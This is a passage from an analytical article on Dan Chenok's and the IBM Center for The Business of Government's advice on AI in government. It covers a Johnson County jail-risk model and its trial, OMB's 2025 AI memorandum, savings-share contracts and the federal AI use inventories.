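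Of those 200 people, 102 had gone to jail in 2015. The team judged this nearly 500 percent better than picking names at random and 25 percent better than a simple rule using one or two facts. The test used old records and measured only the accuracy of the predictions, so nobody had offered these people help based on them. The 2018 report said only that the county hoped its services would keep people out of jail.

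A randomized test of the outreach began in May 2019 and was still under way two years later, according to *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021). Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues published the results in *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025), three years after the podcast. The researchers assigned county residents who had a history of mental health needs and had been in jail in the past three years to an outreach group or a control group. Each month the county's crisis team received 100 names from the outreach group: 40 at high risk of returning to jail, 40 at medium risk and 20 at low risk. The team didn't know anyone's risk level. They telephoned first, then knocked on the door or, once the pandemic had begun, sent a letter.

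Outreach had small and inconsistent effects on arrests and jail among people at medium and low risk. The results for the high-risk group over the following year were:

| Outcome | Control group | Estimated effect of outreach | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the county's mental health services | 16% | +10.8 points | 0.002 |
| Arrested in one of the two largest cities | 24% | −6.0 points | 0.10 |
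| Returned to jail | 51% | −3.7 points | 0.41 |
| Days in jail | 44.1 | −11.8 | 0.08 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if outreach had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Only the increase in the use of services has a p-value below that threshold. For returns to jail, the margin of error ranges from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 5. The drop in days spent in jail is more encouraging, but the pandemic disrupted the outreach, the courts and the police. Rodolfa and colleagues write that 3,221 people took part in the trial, but the groups in their table add up to 1,523, and the difference is unexplained.

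The researchers also found a fairness problem. Among people who did return to jail, the model had picked out white people at a rate 50 percent higher than others, so white people would have received more of the help. The researchers could correct this by setting a different cut-off score for each group, without making the predictions less accurate overall.

The county has better evidence for a separate programme that uses no AI. Since November 2016, jail staff have asked new arrivals eight questions about their mental health. From March 2017, if a resident's answers suggested serious mental illness, county workers telephoned them as soon as they left jail. *Reducing Re-arrests through Light Touch Mental Health Outreach* (Batistich, Evans and Phillips, 2021) compares residents with people from neighbouring counties, who answered the same questions but got no call. After the calls began, the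 share of people back in jail within 60 days fell by 7.8 percentage points more among residents than among the others. The estimate for a full year was about the same size but not statistically significant. Contacting each person cost about $15.

Johnson County announced that this study had confirmed a reduction in returns to jail, which it credited to the questionnaire and the calls. The draft dates from October 2021, some months before Chenok's interview. He may have conflated the two programmes, though he did not say where his information came from.

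Chenok told the story again in 2025, in Government Technology's *AI Adoption, Governance and Impact*, a white paper that IBM sponsored and helped to prepare. The paper does not name the Kansas county, but the story is clearly the same. This time he said that AI "could help the county design better programs", with the aim of reducing reoffending over time. This claim is safer because it reports no result, but it still doesn't fit the project well. The model relied heavily on facts such as a person's age at first booking, which no programme can change, and a factor that predicts jail well does not necessarily cause it.

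According to the white paper, Chenok also said that the Center worked with the county to test the AI. In 2018, the Center and the Partnership had credited the University of Chicago with that work. The Center's known role was to interview county staff for the report and, according to the Center's *AI Event* (2018), to include the county's criminal justice coordinator on a panel.

### The argument for central leadership

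Chenok made his fullest argument for leadership from the centre of government in *A Call to Action* (2022), a National Academy of Public Administration study of cybersecurity jobs. Congress ordered the study, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, commissioned it. Chenok chaired the panel of five with Karen Evans, who had once led federal IT policy at OMB.

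The podcast hosts put the shortage at half a million unfilled jobs across government and business. Chenok said the panel's plan was to teach computer security in schools, improve college training, match trained people to jobs, and collect statistics to see whether this worked. Many agencies already did some of this, so the panel wanted one office to lead them. MeriTalk's *NAPA Recommends NCD Build National Cyber Workforce Development Strategy* reported that the panel chose the Office of the National Cyber Director, then a new part of the White House, for this role, and that it would work with CISA and OMB.

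He reasoned from his own career. NIST, the standards agency, had done what he called great work on national strategies, but these had not reached the whole of government. Agencies respond differently when the White House speaks, especially if OMB's control of budgets is involved. Chenok admitted that after many years at OMB he was "probably biased a little bit". He said the Center had research from other countries that supported his view, but did not name it. In one example from 2001, OMB used its control of budgets to hold up money for systems whose agencies had neglected security.

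Unlike OMB, the new cyber director did not control the budget process. The panel wanted Congress to make sure the director had authority over budgets and performance. But FCW (2022), the trade publication once called Federal Computer Week, noted that the panel did not detail the changes in law this would require. CISA replied that it valued the recommendations. In the podcast a few months later, Chenok said that agencies were starting to carry out parts of the plan and that he might have "a more tangible outcome" in another six months.

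### Generative AI, 2024

The question of who should lead came up again when the Center turned to generative AI. In early 2024, the Center and the Partnership brought together federal officials who deliver benefits and other services. The officials saw immediate uses for AI in writing code to replace old systems and in automating routine tasks so staff could spend time "on customers, not forms". They also expected AI to spread errors and bias as efficiently as benefits.

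The Partnership for Public Service's *Perspectives on the ethical use of artificial intelligence in government* gives the officials' recommendations. Each agency should have an internal ethics body with real power, train its leaders and current staff, and put technical, personnel and policy people on the same hiring team. They also wanted looser hiring rules and steady funding from Congress, since President Biden's executive order on AI had given them duties without money. The summary does not quote Chenok.

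Boinodiris (2024), who leads IBM's work on trustworthy AI and helped give the keynote at the meeting, added her own advice on the Center's website. She suggested that agencies use hackathons, short competitions to build software, to teach employees about risk. Teams would attend workshops beforehand, and judges would score the product, its documentation and the team's analysis of unintended effects. The advice is practical, but it comes from IBM's business side, and the officials' summary does not mention it.

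In September 2024 the Center gathered 30 experts for a roundtable on responsible AI. They liked uses that help people find and understand information, such as putting official documents into plain English, giving call-centre staff quick answers and making grants easier to find. One participant complained that few governments had $200 million to build a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Few would need to, since they can pay to use an existing one. The experts had a more serious worry about data. The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Insights from our "Ensuring Responsible AI for Society" Roundtable* (2024) explains that cities and states define the same terms differently, so an AI system that compares their data may produce nonsense.

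Bias concerned them most. They wanted people to make the important decisions and check AI output, even when a contractor had built the system. They also favoured central control under a chief AI officer or, where there was none, the chief data officer. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2025) called chief AI officers "still relatively rare" in its summary, but this was out of date for the federal government because OMB had told agencies to appoint them in March 2024. Chenok is again not quoted, and his agreement with particular points is a guess.

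In October 2024, Chenok signed the foreword to *Navigating Generative AI in Government* (Richter 2024). Alexander Richter, a professor at Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand, drew on two roundtables of officials and AI specialists in Australia. Richter grouped the obstacles to using generative AI under knowledge, skills and attitude: agencies have no strategy for dividing work between people and AI, employees don't know how to work with it, and many distrust it or fear for their jobs.

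Richter mainly recommended an AI governance office to oversee projects and ethical standards, with some local control so that the people responsible for each system could also manage its risks. He advised agencies to look for a measurable return from simple uses, such as automated IT support, before going further. He also advised them to improve their data, train staff, use a variety of AI tools and allow safe experiments. Most of this advice rests on participants' opinions, and his list of possible uses is broader than his evidence. It includes forecasting a city's hourly energy demand, a task that does not need generative AI and for which he cites a demonstration of IBM's watsonx.

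Chenok wrote the foreword with Nicholas Flood, an IBM vice president in Australia. They highlighted ethical and consistent use of AI, adaptable rules, training, and investment in data. They also called innovation, public engagement and transparency "essential". They did not mention the governance office, although it would have fit Chenok's argument about cybersecurity.

They also wrote that generative AI improves "explainability" by turning complicated data into understandable content. The June 2019 post had addressed the harder problem of finding out how an algorithm reached its decision. A chatbot can write a clear letter explaining why an agency refused someone a benefit even if it has no access to the real reason, so the letter may be wrong.

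## Advice on AI in government, 2025 and 2026

During the handover to Donald Trump's second administration, Chenok wrote in his introduction to an issue of the Center's magazine that new appointees would have to deal with two trends, AI and "future shocks", the Center's term for pandemics, cyberattacks, supply chain failures and similar crises. He left the details to the magazine's articles. Within months, OMB rewrote the rules on how agencies use AI.

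### OMB's memorandum of April 2025

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), a memorandum from OMB director Russell Vought, withdrew the Biden administration's M-24-10 and told agencies to adopt AI faster. In the White House announcement (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

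Even so, Vought kept most of what the Biden administration had built, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) points out. The main differences concern AI that could do serious harm:

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officers, governance boards, yearly lists of AI uses | Yes | Yes |
| AI that needs extra safeguards | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | One category, "high-impact" |
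| Test for extra safeguards | Output controls or significantly influences an outcome | Output is a principal basis for a decision or action |
| Waivers | Allowed | Allowed, with a public summary of each |
| Deadline for the safeguards | 1 December 2024 | April 2026 |

Vought presumes that some uses are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, crime forecasts, decisions on benefits, and the hiring and firing of federal staff. An agency that disagrees about a particular system must explain why in writing. A system can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision.

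The new test is narrower, because software can influence a decision without being a principal basis for it. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) compares uses that appear in both the 2024 and 2025 lists. Of the uses agencies had flagged under the old rules, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Eight others gained the label. Agencies also apply the test inconsistently. Two Justice Department offices gave opposite labels to what appears to be the same tool, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend.

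For high-impact AI, an agency must do seven things:

1. Test the system before using it, with real-world results in mind.
2. Write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.
3. Watch for errors and harm once the system is in use.
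4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Keep suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Offer the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate.

If a system does not comply, the agency must stop using it. Small, short pilots are exempt when the chief AI officer certifies them, but the agency should still follow the practices where it can. The officer may also waive a requirement that would increase the overall risk or interfere with critical work.

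Part of this comes from Chenok's years at OMB. Vought's section on impact assessments cites M-03-22, the 2003 privacy guidance, and the section of the E-Government Act that it implements, which Chenok had helped negotiate. But Vought did not make funding depend on compliance, though OMB had done so for computer security in 2000.

Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, describe the change as a shift from "governance-led adoption" to "adoption-led governance". They base this partly on the membership of the Chief AI Officer Council, which coordinates the agencies. By their count, 89 percent of the nine Trump-era members came from another government job, against 19 percent of the 17 Biden-era members. This is weak evidence, because the researchers classified Biden-era members by the job they held before joining and Trump-era members by their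 current one.

Denford and Chenok appeared together at a National Academy of Public Administration event on *Digital Modernization for Government*, a report from the IBM Center for The Business of Government. In his foreword to the report, Chenok noted that its authors had written earlier Center reports, including one on AI.

### Chenok on the new administration

Chenok is not known to have commented publicly on M-25-21 or on AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision. He is also not known to have defended or criticized the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by name. Trump created DOGE in January 2025, and Elon Musk led it for its first four months. It promised to modernize federal technology but became better known for cutting staff. Its status is now unclear, according to Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal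 AI adoption*.

Chenok came closest to the subject on 6 May 2025, at a forum on the future of public service. Max Stier of the Partnership for Public Service accused the administration of "burning down our public infrastructure" (transcript, Brookings, *The Future of Public Service*, 2025). Chenok called the period "a time of significant change" and praised civil servants. Stier later said he would be "a little bit less diplomatic than Dan". Chenok did not explain his restraint, but IBM sells to the government, and the Center needs officials from every administration to take part in its work.

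Chenok wanted agencies to share systems for personnel and finance instead of running "37 different redundant systems" for the same function. He said government "tends to think about technology in big leaps", with one large contract for one large system, and that it should buy in small pieces and learn from each. He also said AI could help against fraud, provided it got services to honest applicants faster as well.

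Chenok drew a lesson about trust from the Center's work in Australia. People tend to assume that a new technology adds risk, so officials should compare its risks with those people already live with. His example was driverless cars. He also agreed that the Privacy Act, which he once oversaw at OMB, needed modernizing, saying "that was 25 years ago and it was old then."

A month before the forum, Chenok had returned to the subject of savings in his foreword to the IBM Center's *How Technology Can Drive Government Efficiency* (2025). The report is a companion to another study by the Technology CEO Council, which still has IBM's chief executive as a member. In the foreword and in a post for the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2025), Chenok wrote that technology could reduce federal costs "significantly", but this time he gave no figure. The report's introduction compares older studies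 with "this estimate", although no estimate comes before it.

Much of the report is about fraud and payment errors. Before the government paid a medical claim, AI would compare the treatment a doctor authorized with the patient's records and the bill. Agencies too small to afford such tools could share a central service.

The report's case for commercial shared services is weaker. It describes a $2.5 billion agreement to modernize federal payroll that did not get through its trial phase, and a $75 million personnel system that was still not in use after six years. Both were contracts with outside suppliers, so their failure is a poor argument for relying more on industry.

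The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Weekly Roundup* (2025) listed Chenok's post alongside news of coming layoffs in the General Services Administration's technology branch. Neither his post nor his foreword covers how agencies would modernize with fewer technical staff.

The statements about AI agents that appear near Chenok's name come from IBM's business side. Chenok's profile on Thinkers360, a site where experts list their work, carries a July 2025 guide to agents for federal leaders. The guide credits four members of IBM Consulting, who call such AI "a trusted digital teammate". Another IBM publication, *Government in the AI era*, tells governments that "the greatest risk of all is inaction". Chenok was more cautious in the white paper IBM sponsored in 2025.

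### Paying for AI in states and localities

For that paper, Government Technology reported on interviews with 17 officials from 15 state and local agencies. Chenok's advice there is for states and localities, which have their own rules on budgets and contracts:

- **Business cases.** Show lawmakers and budget officials what an AI project would do for taxpayers and for the people who use the service.
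- **Multiyear funds.** Set aside technology money that lasts longer than one budget year.
- **Shared savings.** Let a company pay for an AI system in return for a percentage of the money it saves.
- **Training.** Teach employees to use AI safely and to "avoid overusing it", so that software does not make decisions that people should make.

A savings-share contract is attractive to a government with no money to invest, but the two sides have to agree on what the work would have cost without the AI, and nobody can observe that baseline.

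Here is an invented example. A county spends $10 million a year processing permits. A company installs an AI system at its own expense, for $2 million, and will receive 40 percent of the savings for five years. The county's processing costs then fall to $8 million a year. What the county owes depends on the baseline:

| Agreed baseline | Measured saving per year | Payment to company per year | County's total cost per year | Company's receipts over five years |
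|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8.5 million | $0.5 million | $0.2 million | $8.2 million | $1 million |
| $10 million | $2 million | $0.8 million | $8.8 million | $4 million |
| $11.5 million | $3.5 million | $1.4 million | $9.4 million | $7 million |

The AI does the same work in each row. With the lowest baseline, the company loses half its investment, and with the highest, it gets back three and a half times what it spent.

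Last year's cost can also be the wrong baseline, even though it looks like a fair compromise. Suppose the county had already begun to put its forms online, which alone would have cut the cost to $8.5 million. With a baseline of $10 million, the county would pay $8.8 million in all, $300,000 a year more than if it had never signed. It could protect itself by introducing the AI in some offices before others and comparing their costs.

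The same white paper reports that Nebraska used generative AI to analyse 400,000 pages of financial regulations in 45 minutes. A vendor estimated that the job would have taken 18 months by hand. If the state had agreed to share the savings, that uncertain baseline would have determined most of its bill.

A company paid a share of what it saves by stopping benefit payments will earn more if its software rejects people who qualify. The contract would have to deduct wrongful refusals from those savings, and the government would have to look for them, since many people never appeal.

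### The Center's reports

*GenAI and the Future of Government Work* is the Center's main study of federal jobs in this period. William Resh, a professor at Georgia State University, and five contributors rated federal occupations on how well generative AI can work alongside people in a job, how far it can extend what they do, and how far it can replace them. The scores were high on the first two measures and moderate to low on replacement.

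The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *New Report* found that the results varied by type of work. Engineers, data scientists and doctors stand to gain the most productivity. Clerical staff who enter data or process transactions face the most pressure from automation, and manual trades face little. Resh recommended retraining people in the exposed jobs and hiring people who combine data skills with good communication.

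Scores like these show what AI could do with a job's tasks, but not how many people an agency will keep. The Center announced the report under the heading "AI as Partner, Not Replacement", a stronger claim than the scores support. Agencies could still use the time saved to cut jobs, and the administration was cutting staff in 2025.

The Center's other work on AI dealt largely with the states. In *AI in State Government*, Katherine Barrett and Richard Greene, who also write the Center's series on state and local government, examined how states were using AI. In its summary, the Center reported significant recent progress, especially in experiments with generative AI. Barrett and Greene stressed the need to keep AI transparent and accountable and to preserve human judgment.

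In December 2025 the Center announced a report on using AI to evaluate government programmes. The same month it published an account of a roundtable on AI in child welfare that it had held with the University of Michigan School of Social Work. Participants came from 14 states, Washington, D.C., and Switzerland. The principle of human judgment is especially important in child welfare, because acting on a wrong prediction could separate a family or leave a child in danger.

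*Five Pillars of Effective Government* followed on 14 January 2026. Chenok may be one of its authors. A tag on the IBM Center's website lists him with Margie Graves and Michael Keegan, but the announcement names only Graves and Keegan as "report co-authors". The pillars are the five subjects of the Center's research agenda. The technology pillar includes using AI, on the condition that agencies do so ethically and put people first.

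The announcement also includes the claim that isolated reforms, however good, cannot "deliver sustained improvement". This is too strong, since the merger of federal payroll systems was a fairly isolated reform and still cut costs sharply at two agencies. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Chenok's advice to proceed in small steps, unless an agency takes them in all five areas at once.

*The Innovation Adoption Kit*, a more recent report by Kevin Hawickhorst of the Foundation for American Innovation, deals with replacing old federal systems while keeping up with new technology. Hawickhorst drew on a roundtable at which the Navy's chief technology officer gave the keynote. The Center expects its next group of reports from late 2026. Chenok is still its executive director, according to MeriTalk's *Dan Chenok*.

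### The evidence from federal agencies

Federal agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, five times as many as in 2023. Brookings puts the increase over 2024 at 69 percent and attributes part of it to clearer instructions on what to report. The lists leave out the Department of Defense, which accounts for about $90 billion of the $91.8 billion in potential AI contract spending that Denford and colleagues counted in 2026.

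Large agencies reported an average of 211 AI uses each in 2025, compared with 48 at midsize agencies and five at small ones. This gap supports Chenok's case for shared services, since a small agency is unlikely to have the staff to buy and check AI on its own. Brookings also recommends common tools and contracts, but does not require a commercial provider, the option preferred in the Center's efficiency report.

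The figures offer less clear evidence about small steps. Nearly 60 percent of the uses with a reported stage were pilots or not yet deployed. Many of these projects are new, so the high share may only reflect rapid growth. But agencies also seem to find it easier to start projects than to finish them on their own. Agency staff and contractors had developed roughly equal shares of the projects not yet in use, while contractors had worked on 72 percent of those in full use. Agencies reported who developed the system in fewer than half of all entries.

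Chenok's proposal for multiyear funds addresses a real problem, because federal agencies plan their budgets long before they spend the money, and AI can change considerably in that time. The government already has such a fund, the Technology Modernization Fund, which has paid for more than 60 projects at 34 agencies, with $51 million going to AI. Agencies usually have to repay the money from savings or later budgets, and Brookings warns that uncertainty over repayment may discourage them from applying. The fund also lost its legal authority for two months before Congress renewed it. A state that follows Chenok's advice would need clear repayment terms and a legislature that keeps the fund going.

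Training is harder to judge because the lists do not show how well employees use AI. Hiring has slowed. From the start of 2025 to March 2026, the government advertised 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI skills, compared with 318 postings in 2024 alone. Brookings adds that employees may have become more reluctant to adopt AI because DOGE linked it to job cuts.

Safeguards are the clearest weakness. More than 85 percent of the high-impact systems in use in 2025 lacked some of the required information on how the agency was controlling the risks. Agencies had until April 2026 to document the safeguards in M-25-21, and missing information does not prove that nobody tested a system. But agencies were already using these systems, and the public could not tell which ones they had checked.

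A count of systems also does not show whether they help anyone. In *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value*, Georgetown University's Beeck Center (2026) argues that governments should measure faster approvals, shorter waits and fewer wrongful refusals. It objects that much federal AI looks for fraud and errors, while eligible Americans miss out on more than $140 billion in benefits each year, partly because applying is difficult. The count itself is uncertain. The Beeck Center gives a 2024 total of 1,757 uses, which would mean that the number more than doubled in a year.

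Its main example of public value is Wisconsin, where the agency that licenses nurses, builders and other workers used AI to shorten waiting times. The state issued 35 percent more licences in 2023 and 2024 than in any earlier two-year period, which meant an estimated $54 million in extra wages. These results are closer to what the public cares about than a list of tools, but the increase may also reflect more applications or other changes at the agency.

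Chenok's advice partly meets the Beeck Center's standard. He wants business cases to show value to the people who use a service, and fraud controls that speed up honest claims. But a business case is a forecast, and he did not say how an agency should check it afterwards. A savings-share contract does require measurement, but only of money. Under such a contract, Wisconsin's agency would have owed the company for getting nurses to work sooner only if the agency's own costs had also fallen.
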